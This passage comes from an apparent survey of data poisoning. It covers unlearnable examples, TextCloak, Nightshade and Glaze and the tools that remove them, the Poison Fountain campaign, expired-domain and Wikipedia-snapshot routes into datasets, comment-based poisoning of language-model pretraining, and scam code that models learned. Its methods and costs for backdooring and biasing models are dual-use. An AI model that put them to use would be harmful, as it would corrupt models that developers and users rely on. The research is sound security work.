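| Ordinary | 94.62% | 15.70% | 61.35% | 10.12% |
| With random noise | 94.26% | 17.32% | 63.36% | 27.56% |
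| Adversarial | 85.18% | 84.18% | 86.74% | 84.57% |

Adversarial training restored nearly all the accuracy it could reach on clean data. The attack in the last column adds a random pattern to each class, which requires no model, yet ordinary training learned little besides the pattern. In a related test, however, the random patterns had no effect on a DenseNet-121.

Tao and colleagues also analysed a version of the linear example with many weak features and one strong feature, which averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A poisoner can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. If the weak features have size 0.01, more than 10,000 of them together outweigh the strong feature, since 10,000 × 0.01² = 1. The best classifier for the poisoned data then misclassifies more than half of normal data. The best linear classifier under adversarial training uses only the strong feature.

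Adversarial training lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks, by about 9 points in the table. Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Against their own poisons, adversarial training reached 83.01% on CIFAR-10, less than the 85.34% that ordinary training reached with 90% of the images poisoned. So for general accuracy, the defence seems worthwhile only when nearly all the data may be poisoned. The proof also covers only the average loss, which can stay low even if the model misclassifies one chosen target.

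Adversarial training also doesn't cover a backdoor trigger that changes some pixels by far more than ε, and it may do harm here. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found that the more they hardened a network against adversarial examples, the more vulnerable it became to backdoors. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020) gives a narrower version of the finding, that hardened networks rely on different features and so learn triggers more readily when the triggers appear consistently with one class. This fits the account in Section 2, because adversarial training removes many faint clues to the label, while a bright stamp survives every small perturbation and is a more reliable clue than most of those that remain.

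Later work has mostly supported the trade-off. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarizes five studies, including Weng's, as generally finding that networks hardened against certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. Pang and colleagues also tried to clean their poisoned models by adversarial retraining. On the skin-lesion photographs, ordinary test-time attacks then succeeded less than 40% of the time, but the combined attack still succeeded nearly 80% of the time, with pixel changes about a thirtieth as large.

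Gao, Wu and colleagues tested many combinations in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* and found that whether the harm occurs depends on the type and size of the perturbations used in training. A defender would want to train against changes that resemble the trigger, but the attacker chooses the trigger and has no reason to reveal it before the model is in use.

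## Poisoning by data owners: unlearnable examples and Nightshade

People who post photographs or drawings online have little control over who collects their pictures for training. In 2020 researchers began to offer them poisoning as protection, starting with Fawkes, a program that alters photographs to stop face-recognition systems from learning who is in them. A data owner can alter every picture before anyone else has it, which few of the attackers in earlier sections could do. But the owner gets only one attempt at each picture, because they can't change copies that others have already made.

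### Noise that leaves little to learn

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted to alter a selfie so that it would still make a good profile picture but be useless as a training example. They searched for noise that lowers a network's loss, unlike the noise in adversarial examples, which raises it.

As Section 2 explained, how much a picture changes a weight depends on 1 minus the probability the network gives the right label. An untrained network with ten classes gives the right label a probability of about 0.1, so this factor is about 0.9. Suppose the network then learns that a faint pattern means "bird", and gives "bird" a probability of 0.99 whenever the pattern is present. For those pictures the factor falls to 0.01, so the network learns about one-ninetieth as much from them about what birds look like.

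The owner chooses noise δᵢ for each picture xᵢ by solving

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ min over δᵢ of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ, θ), yᵢ) ], with no colour value changing by more than ε

The method chooses both the weights and the noise to reduce the same loss, whereas adversarial training replaces the inner minimum with a maximum and so chooses noise that increases the loss. The owner's program trains a surrogate for a few steps, then adjusts each picture's noise to lower the surrogate's loss, cutting any change above ε back to that limit. It repeats this until the surrogate makes almost no errors. The surrogate gets little training between adjustments, presumably because it would otherwise learn what is in the pictures, leaving little loss for the noise to reduce.

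Huang and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 training picture, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered pictures classified 19.93% of normal test pictures correctly, compared with 94.77% when trained on the originals. Three other types of network trained on the same altered data scored between 18.89% and 29.00%. When all the pictures in a class shared one noise pattern, the ResNet-18 scored 16.42%. A trainer could get around random class patterns, like those in Section 4, by stopping after about 15 passes through the data, but this did not work against Huang and colleagues' class patterns.

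All of this assumes that every picture in the dataset has the noise. When 80% of the pictures had it, accuracy was 86.85%, compared with 84.30% for networks trained on only the clean pictures. When 40% had it, the figures were 93.10% and 92.56%. The protected pictures therefore added little to accuracy, but they did not spoil what the network learned from the others. That may be enough for an owner who only wants to withhold data.

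An owner who wants a model not to recognise something needs to protect every example of it. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with noise added to all the bird images, and only those, failed on birds but did about as well as before on the other nine classes. Huang and colleagues also protected all the training photographs of 50 of the more than 10,000 people in a face dataset. The network recognised those 50 people in 16% of clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else.

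That test used a classifier with one category per person. Face verification, which compares the features of two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, still worked fairly well on the 50, because the network had learned features that apply to faces in general from the other people. Verification failed only when the whole collection had noise, and no individual can arrange that.

### A shortcut made to order

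Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, asked why several different methods of making such noise all work. They subtracted the original pictures from the altered ones, gave the noise the pictures' labels, and trained a linear classifier on the noise alone. It fitted 100% of the noise from Huang and colleagues' method, and between 91.5% and 100% for the other methods they tried. A linear classifier fitted only 49.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. The noise was *almost linearly separable*, meaning that flat boundaries can sort nearly all of it by class. A deep network can learn such boundaries long before it learns the shapes of the objects in the pictures.

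This makes the noise a shortcut, like the grass behind the cows in Section 1, but one that people can't see. To check that separability was enough, Yu and colleagues made noise without using any network. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around it, and turned the points into faint image patterns. This noise did as much damage as optimised noise. Making it for ImageNet took seconds, while earlier methods took dozens of hours.

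*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) reports an exception, a type of noise that works even though it is not linearly separable. A fixed formula computes each pixel of this noise from its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of the noise, yet a ResNet-18 trained on pictures containing it scored just 13.77%. A small two-layer convolutional network can separate the noise, so unlearnable noise may need to be simple enough to learn first, rather than linearly separable.

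They also questioned whether networks learn nothing else. They took networks trained on protected pictures, froze the features, and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean pictures. A network with random weights reached 35.97% accuracy this way. One trained on the adversarial poisons of Fowl and colleagues reached 69.99%, although its original answers had been worse than guessing. For six of the eleven protected datasets, the learned features gave accuracy at least 10 percentage points higher than random ones. Huang and colleagues' noise was much better at keeping networks from learning useful features, with accuracy of 39.56% when each picture had a separate pattern and 34.09% when each class shared one.

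A trainer is unlikely to use this to get around the protection. The 5,000 clean pictures are a tenth of CIFAR-10, and Fowl and colleagues' experiments in Section 4 imply that training from scratch on that many works better. The finding matters more for privacy, because a model that does badly on a test may still have learned what the owner wanted to keep out of it.

### How trainers can undo the noise

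Adversarial training (Section 4) removes most of the effect. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared it with their own method, which takes less computation. They train a linear classifier on the protected pictures, which gives one pattern of weights per class, and these patterns resemble the noise. They then remove the part of each picture x that lies along those patterns by replacing x with x − QQᵀx, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the patterns. For CIFAR-10, this removes only 10 of 3,072 dimensions.

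| Training pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Subtracting linear patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Loss-lowering noise, different for each picture | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| Loss-lowering noise, one pattern per class | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Noise computed from neighbouring pixels | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |
| One pixel changed, the same for a whole class | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
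| One changed pixel plus loss-lowering noise | 20.11% | 12.22% | 39.43% |

Adversarial training fails against the single pixel because that pixel changes by far more than the 8 levels used in training. Neither method works well on the combination in the last row, so an owner who uses it can still hinder a trainer who relies on only one of them.

Trainers can often use an even simpler countermeasure, ordinary image compression. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) tested compression methods, including JPEG and conversion to greyscale, against 12 kinds of protective noise. Compression restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% on average, about 38 points higher than the best earlier preprocessing method. The most effective type of compression depended on the surrogate model used to produce the noise.

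Converting images to grey helps when the noise mostly changes their colour. A common formula computes brightness as 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue. Noise that raises red by 8 levels and lowers green by 4 changes the brightness by only 0.04 of a level, so converting to grey removes it. JPEG compression discards fine detail. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined its effect on noise meant to stop image generators from learning a new object. Before compression, the changes to pixel values clustered around two peaks. Afterwards they formed a single peak resembling random error, so JPEG had replaced the optimised signal with harmless noise.

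Liu and colleagues also tried, with limited success, to design noise that survives compression. Even an owner whose noise survived would have to anticipate every method that trainers might invent later, because trainers can keep the old pictures until they have a method that works.

### Text that spoils a model

*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) cites work that extends unlearnable examples to music, medical images, graphs and text. Text is difficult because any change to a word is visible. Early methods replaced or inserted single words associated with a class label. This suits a program that sorts reviews into good and bad, but not the fine-tuning of a language model on questions and free-form answers, which have no class labels.

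*TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the questions and leaves the answers unchanged. The rewriting model produces four versions of each batch of questions. The method fine-tunes a surrogate model on each version and tests it on clean questions. A version scores higher the worse its surrogate performs, and loses points if its meaning drifts too far from the original or if it reads less naturally. The rewriting model then learns to favour versions that scored above the group's average.

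The model Qwen3-8B averaged 69.4% over six sets of test questions after fine-tuning on the original text and 51.7% after fine-tuning on the rewritten text. The older methods lowered the average by less than 3 points. Results varied widely between subjects. On school science questions, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 37.7%, below the 78.7% the model scored without fine-tuning. On mathematics, it fell only from 38.5% to 34.5%, still above the 20.7% the model scored without fine-tuning. The unauthorised trainer therefore still gained from the protected text on mathematics and on two of the other sets.

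Mixing in clean examples barely helped the trainer. When only 20% of the science examples were protected and the rest were clean examples from a similar collection, accuracy was 40.8%. With medical questions it was 32.0%, compared with 62.7% for clean text. Huang and colleagues found the opposite with pictures, where the model learned as much from the clean examples as it would have without the protected ones. TextCloak's rewrites seem to spoil what the model learns from other people's text as well as withhold their own content, so someone with no data to protect could use them as an ordinary poisoning attack.

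Some of the transfer results make the mechanism hard to judge. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, rewritten text reduced accuracy from 74.2% to 59.7%, but adding five random tokens to the end of each question reduced it to 51.2%. GPT-OSS-20B scored 21.6% on the same questions before fine-tuning, about chance level, and 86.2% after fine-tuning on clean text. These tests may partly measure whether a model puts its answer in the expected form, which is easier to disrupt than knowledge. Zhao and colleagues report that adversarial training was the trainer's best countermeasure and that the protection was weaker when the trainer updated all the model's weights. They tested only fine-tuning, which uses far less data than pretraining.

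### Changing what a word means to an image generator

*Nightshade* attacks the model rather than just withholding a picture from it. It targets text-to-image models, which learn from captioned pictures and then produce a picture to match a written prompt. Most of them are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. The caption serves as the label, and the learned definition of "dog" is whatever the model draws when asked for one.

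Such models train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small fraction of those pictures show any one concept. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) calls this *concept sparsity* and measures it in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures. "Dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions and "fantasy" in 0.04%, and more than 92% of the nouns appear in fewer than 240,000 captions each. A poisoner who wants to change one concept competes only with the pictures of that concept and closely related concepts, and so doesn't need the millions of poisoned pictures that most people had assumed. Chen and colleagues' face-recognition poisons similarly competed only with pictures of one person.

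Shan and colleagues first tried plain mislabelling, such as pairing pictures of cats with captions about dogs. They tested 121 objects and art styles on four models. They trained one model from scratch on a million pictures, with an average of 2,260 related to each concept. Adding 500 mismatched pairs made 77% of its output for the targeted concept wrong, and adding 1,000 made 92% wrong. The other three, Stable Diffusion V2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, were already trained, and the researchers updated them with 100,000 new pictures. With 1,000 mismatched pairs, the attack's success rate on these models passed 90%.

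A filter that compares pictures with captions catches most such pairs, so Nightshade hides the mismatch. To turn "dog" into "cat", the attacker collects real dog pictures whose captions are plainly about dogs. A public image generator supplies "a photo of cat" many times over. The attacker then pairs each dog picture x with one of these cats, xₐ, and looks for the change δ that minimises

‖f(x + δ) − f(xₐ)‖² + α · max(size(δ) − p, 0)

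where f gives a picture's position in a generator's feature space, size(δ) measures how different the altered picture looks to a person, and p is the most difference the attacker will accept. This is the feature collision of Section 3 with captions in place of labels. Generated cats work better than photographs because they are typical and alike. Genuine training pictures vary so much that their pushes on the weights partly cancel, whereas the poisons all push the same way.

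With 50 of these poisons, 70–80% of the pictures that the models generated for a concept did not show that concept, and with 200 the figure was above 84% for every model. These rates come from CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions. By the same measure, unpoisoned models got under 8% of their pictures wrong. A survey of 185 people gave similar results. Poisons made with one generator also worked on the others, with success rates of 72–90% for 200 poisons.

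Replacing "dog" with "puppy" in a prompt doesn't avoid the damage, because the model learns related words together. Shan and colleagues measured the distance between words in the model's text representation and counted how often the updated Stable Diffusion XL failed on each word.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in this range | 100 poisons | 200 poisons | 300 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
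| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Above 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled prompts naming the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, though the two phrases are far apart in that representation. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, the model did badly even on prompts unrelated to any of them. Its score for matching pictures to prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, compared with 0.20 for random noise.

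These counts are small partly because the updates were small. The popular prompt words that Shan and colleagues list appear in 0.07% of captions on average, or about 70 pictures in an update of 100,000, so 100 poisons outnumber them. The 25,000 poisons for the 250 concepts would make up a fifth of such an update. A company that trains from scratch on all its data is harder to poison. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisons needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures, at about 2% of those related to the concept. The pretrained models had seen an average of 986,000 related pictures per concept, and 2% of that is nearly 20,000. This extrapolates far beyond the tested range, but it suggests that one artist could not redefine "dog" alone, though many artists together might. It also suggests that one artist could redefine a rare concept.

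### Detecting and cleaning protected pictures

Shan and colleagues tried several defences against their own attack. Discarding pictures with unusually high loss caught 47% of the poisons, and so did checking that pictures matched their captions. Either way, more than 150 of the 300 poisons remained, which was enough for the attack to work. Writing new captions automatically made little difference either, since the captioning model also described the pictures as dogs.

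Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, had much more success by using the public Nightshade program to generate training data. Anyone can run the program on ordinary pictures to make as many before-and-after pairs as they like. A network trained on these pairs learns to suppress a picture's content and bring out the regular traces Nightshade leaves. Given a new picture, LightShed estimates the added noise, subtracts it and outputs a confidence estimate that the picture had been altered, as described in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025). It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones.

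In the original paper, the Nightshade team argued that if trainers can find the poisoned images and leave them out, the images carry a working "do-not-train" mark, which is what the artist wanted. LightShed weakens this argument because it also restores the images for training. But a company that used it this way would be knowingly removing a protection, and could no longer claim that it had only collected what was online. LightShed's creators share the code only on request and for research. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use Nightshade "are still at risk" of having their work used without consent.

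An image's protection can be removed without knowing which scheme was used. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) used ordinary image-editing models with a simple text prompt to clean pictures protected by six different schemes. In eight case studies, this worked better than the specialised attacks.

The Chicago group's longest exchange with its critics concerns its other program, Glaze, which is meant to stop people from copying an artist's style by fine-tuning a model on 10 or 20 of the artist's works. When a method called IMPRESS removed Glaze's noise, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that IMPRESS had little effect except on the work of famous historical artists, which the models had already learned. Others found that adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with a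 diffusion model also defeated Glaze. The group released version 2.0, but *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested it on a contemporary cartoonist's work and found no improvement against this method. The group then released version 2.1, and Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* describes changes "to resist a new attack". These updates cannot protect pictures that artists had already posted with an older version.

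### Poison Fountain

Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that an anonymous group started a campaign with a broader aim in January 2026. On its website, the group says it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about them. The campaign, Poison Fountain, asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers that collect training data to a "practically endless stream" of poisoned material. A member told *The Register* that this material is computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the participants work for large American AI companies.

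Nobody has shown that it has done so. Landymore notes that it was unclear how many sites would join and whether companies could easily filter the material out. One reason to expect a small effect is that the campaign aims at general damage, which usually takes a far larger share of the data than an attack on one concept (Section 4). Another is that the links are public, so a company can download samples and train a filter on them, much as Foerster and colleagues did with Nightshade. A larger effect would be more likely if TextCloak's resistance to dilution carried over to pretraining, but that is untested.

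The argument for poisoning as self-defence is that the alternatives are weak. A website can list what automated collectors should avoid in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary, and Shan and colleagues point out that owners have no reliable way to check it. Fast Company Middle East adds that the file can also hide artists from search engines. A site can avoid this by naming only the collectors it wants to exclude, but that works only if they identify themselves honestly. The magazine also quotes an expert who calls staying offline impractical for people who need to be seen to make a living. On this view, poisoning a picture with Nightshade is defensive because it harms only those who take the picture without permission.

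That comparison describes the taking accurately but not the harm, because a poisoned generator fails for everyone who uses it. The poison also spreads to related concepts, so one artist's poison can spoil prompts about another's work. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage" from the wider movement.

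Poison Fountain has a weaker claim to self-defence than Nightshade, because the buggy code is not the website owner's work and protects nothing on the site. Its supporters defend it as resistance to a dangerous technology. Their spokesperson argues that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread across the world, and that "what's left is weapons". If the poisoning worked, though, the first people harmed would probably be programmers who trusted a model's code and the people who relied on their software. A website owner who wanted to spare companies that respect opt-outs could list the hidden links in robots.txt, so that only collectors that ignored the file would follow them.

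## How poisoned examples reach web-scale training sets

The website owners who joined Poison Fountain could only hope that crawlers would collect what they published. In most of the experiments in earlier sections, the researchers skipped this step by putting the poisons into the training set themselves, then measured the effects. Those experiments don't show whether an outsider could have put the poisons there, a question that became pressing once training sets grew too large for anyone to check.

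### Captions that nobody reads

Labelling ImageNet by hand cost an estimated several million dollars. Models like CLIP avoid that cost by learning from pictures and the text posted with them online. One network turns each picture into a point in feature space, and a second turns each caption into a point in the same space. Training moves a picture's point towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, the user compares its point with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and picks the nearest.

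Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked contrastive image-text models with plainly false captions. They paired one target photograph with several different captions that mentioned, for example, basketball. With only one false caption, training could fit the pair by moving the caption's embedding toward the photograph's, which would not help the attacker. With varied captions, it is easier to move the photograph's embedding toward theirs.

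With three poisoned image-caption pairs among 3 million, the model gave the target picture the attacker's chosen label, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. A backdoor required more poisoned data. It worked half the time with 300 poisoned pictures, or 0.01% of the data, and a patch that covered less than 1% of the picture. At the poisoning rates earlier clean-label attacks needed, an attacker would have had to alter about a million pictures in CLIP's own training set.

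Anyone can post three pictures online, and Carlini and Terzis argued that at least one attacker was likely to get poison into a training set collected from the web without human review. They did not test this, and added the poisons to the training data themselves. Much of the later work also assumes that the attacker can get poison in. According to the review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), attacks on multimodal contrastive models typically assume that the attacker can already poison a small fraction of the data.

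### Data that changes after someone has collected it

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker could get poisoned examples into such datasets. They noticed that the publishers of many large picture datasets release only a list of web addresses with captions, for reasons of storage, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the pictures later, when an address may lead to a different picture from the one the publisher saw.

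Some web-scale image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, so an attacker can poison them by buying lapsed domains. Whoever buys a domain controls what appears at every address on it. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calculates that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten datasets for no more than $60 a year per dataset. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. Even a new list can contain lapsed domains, because compiling one may take a year.

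They also checked whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They bought a few expired domains from each one, logged the requests, and returned an error message instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Someone who buys the domains can change the pictures but not the captions, which are fixed in the published list. To test whether that was enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing ones whose captions already suited the attack. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, 1,000 replacements made an image safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

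Text collections have a related weakness. Wikipedia regularly publishes full copies of the encyclopedia, and developers train on these instead of the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but any edit present when Wikipedia makes a copy stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that an attacker could have got malicious changes into 6.5% of the articles in the English edition. They doubted that anyone would reach that figure in practice, because Wikipedia can limit how fast people edit and block abusers. They did not test the estimate by making edits themselves.

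The researchers reported the problems to the maintainers of all ten collections and to Wikipedia. Six of the collections now come with a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if the file changes. The researchers also added an option to check these codes to the most widely used download program. Strict checking would discard harmless pictures along with any poison, however, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures. Of 3.3 million pictures in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original codes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back while volunteers undo bad edits. They estimated that a one-day wait would catch about 90% of bad edits.

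Hashes protect only against later changes. A picture that was malicious when the publisher first listed it would pass the check.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection for training language models. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has no trusted earlier version to compare with. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) examines how outsiders might get text into Common Crawl without owning any of the pages. It covers comment sections and advertisements, where websites publish other people's words.

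A planted comment has to get through several stages before it reaches a model. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance for a randomly chosen page as

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

A scan of 181,857 archived pages found comments on 3.4%. For the other two factors, the researchers avoided putting anything harmful online by working on stored copies of such pages, where they replaced real comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The program that extracts plain text from a page, discarding menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

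The filters removed far more, letting through only 5.5% of the pages. Rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8%, a test for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of what remained. Multiplying all the factors gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

Most of the planted comments probably disappeared because the developers would have dropped their pages anyway. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which the researchers did not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. The filters judge whole pages, and one short comment hardly changes a page.

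Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share, but to poison that much, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments. The 3.4% is also a high estimate, because fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and an archived page does not show what spam protection the site uses. However, an attacker may need far fewer than 0.13% of the documents if a few hundred are enough (Section 7).

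Advertisements did not give the attacker a workable way to insert text into the training data. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in archived pages, because a browser fetches an advertisement only when someone opens the page. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared, but in separate frames whose text does not become part of the page. The little text that did become part of the page was stray code or Google's own suggestions.

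Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This removes odd-looking triggers much better than it removes ordinary false statements. When Graf and colleagues rewrote documents with GPT-4o-mini, a plain claim that one company was better than another remained in 65.3% of them, compared with 6.7% for a nonsense trigger word and 1.2% for strings of random characters.

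### What the comments did to trained models

The researchers then trained models from scratch on web text with planted claims that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They tested each model on 20 new statements per pair and counted how often it gave a higher probability to the statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50%. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on clean conversations, as developers do to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

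| Model size | Stage | No poison | 0.001% of text | 0.01% of text | 0.1% of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | After pretraining | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| 65 million weights | After fine-tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion weights | After pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion weights | After fine-tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

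The larger model learned the bias from less poison, but clean fine-tuning removed most of the bias. The poisons in the table were formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. When the claims appeared in a more natural layout without speaker labels, they still raised the larger model's score by 18.2 points after pretraining at the highest poisoning rate, but this effect disappeared after fine-tuning.

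These rates are also higher than they look, because they are shares of the text rather than of the documents. If a typical page has 750 words, a 37.5-word comment on 0.13% of pages makes up only 0.0065% of the text. Reaching even the lowest rate in the table would then require poisoned comments on about 15% of the pages that have comments. Graf and colleagues show that comments can get into a training set, but not whether a realistic number of them would bias a finished assistant. All their models were also far smaller than current commercial ones.

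### Access at later stages

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by the training stage they target, including pretraining, fine-tuning and learning from human feedback. Fewer people can reach the data used in later stages, but those datasets are smaller, so each poisoned example makes up a larger share.

Many developers fine-tune on datasets or start from models that strangers have uploaded to public repositories. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model's weights can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Because such an agent carries out commands as well as writing text, a planted behaviour can do damage before anyone reads the agent's output.

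Developers also pay contractors to write and grade example answers. Reviewers check much of this work, but they may miss carefully made poisons. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected pictures from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the correctly labeled poisons. Written answers may be easier or harder to judge than pictures.

Users can influence a system through what they say to it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016, after 16 hours online, because trolls had got it to post offensive messages. A developer who collects feedback before training on it has time to screen it.

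| Source of training data | Who could add poison | Evidence of access |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and pictures | People who publish, edit or comment online, or buy lapsed domains | Demonstrated for lists of picture addresses; estimated for Wikipedia; simulated for comments |
| Public datasets and models | Whoever uploads them | Direct, if a developer chooses to use the upload |
| Contractors' examples | The contractors, or anyone who takes over their accounts | Inferred from the work they do |
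| User feedback | Any user whose conversations or ratings the developer trains on | One early incident, Tay |
| Text written by another model | Anyone who can influence that model or the text it rewrites | Simulated: rewriting kept about two-thirds of plain false claims |

### What has happened outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already poisoned image datasets through expired domains and found none. One domain fit the pattern, but it belonged to a reseller who was using it to show advertisements.

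Unwanted text has almost certainly reached commercial language models. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the set of text fragments, or tokens, that the model reads and writes. Developers usually build a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the fragments that most often occur side by side, so a long phrase gets its own token only if it is common in their data. Over 40% of GPT-4o's tokens with more than two Chinese characters were phrases from pornography or online gambling. The researchers estimated from one such token's position in the vocabulary that pages related to a single adult-film actress made up about 0.5% of the model's Chinese training data.

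OpenAI has not published that data, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The text used to build a vocabulary may also differ from the text used for training. GPT-4o could correctly explain only 43.7% of the spam tokens, compared with 88.0% of normal ones, which suggests that it saw little of the spam in later training. The spammers were presumably trying to attract customers rather than influence the model, but their spam still shows how much repetitive junk could get past a leading developer's filters.

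In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a program to trade cryptocurrency, and the code it wrote sent the private key of the user's wallet to a scam website. The user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. The scammers had published documentation for their fake service on several popular sites for programmers. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) checked how common such answers were. They used the contents of known scam pages to write more than 265,000 ordinary-sounding programming requests, and gave them to four commercial models without web search. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address.

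They next tried the 1,377 requests that had produced malicious code from all four models on seven newer ones. The newer models produced malicious code at rates from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused 40% of the requests, to 47.3% for DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1. The requests were deliberately hard cases, and a programmer with everyday requests would meet the problem much less often. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learned the addresses from their training data. That is the most likely explanation for many of the addresses, but about a quarter of the 1,377 requests mentioned a scam site by name, and a model might also invent a plausible address that a scammer happens to own.

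Propaganda is harder to trace to training data. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to win readers. An audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses, but a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false story it has just found without having trained on it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which reports these figures, describes a language model whose developers removed the network's sites from its training data.

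A Reddit group spreads invented facts for AI companies to collect. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on current web pages, so the group may have caused this error without affecting any model's weights.

To prove that planted text had changed a deployed model, an investigator would have to find the text in the training data and get the false answer with web search turned off. Ideally, they would also compare the model with one trained without that text. For most commercial models, only the developer could do this. Outsiders don't know which pages developers collect or how they filter them, and Graf and colleagues' survival rates come from a single open set of filters. The scam addresses come closest to this standard, since the models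 produced them without searching, but nobody has publicly traced them to particular training documents.

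## How many poisoned documents it takes to change a language model

Developers pretrain large language models on trillions of tokens. If an attacker must poison a fixed share of that text, attacks become harder as datasets grow, since even 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. If a fixed number of documents is enough, attacks become easier, because the attacker has more places to put the same amount of poison. Until 2025, researchers could not tell from pretraining experiments which case was true.

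### A hundred examples in instruction tuning

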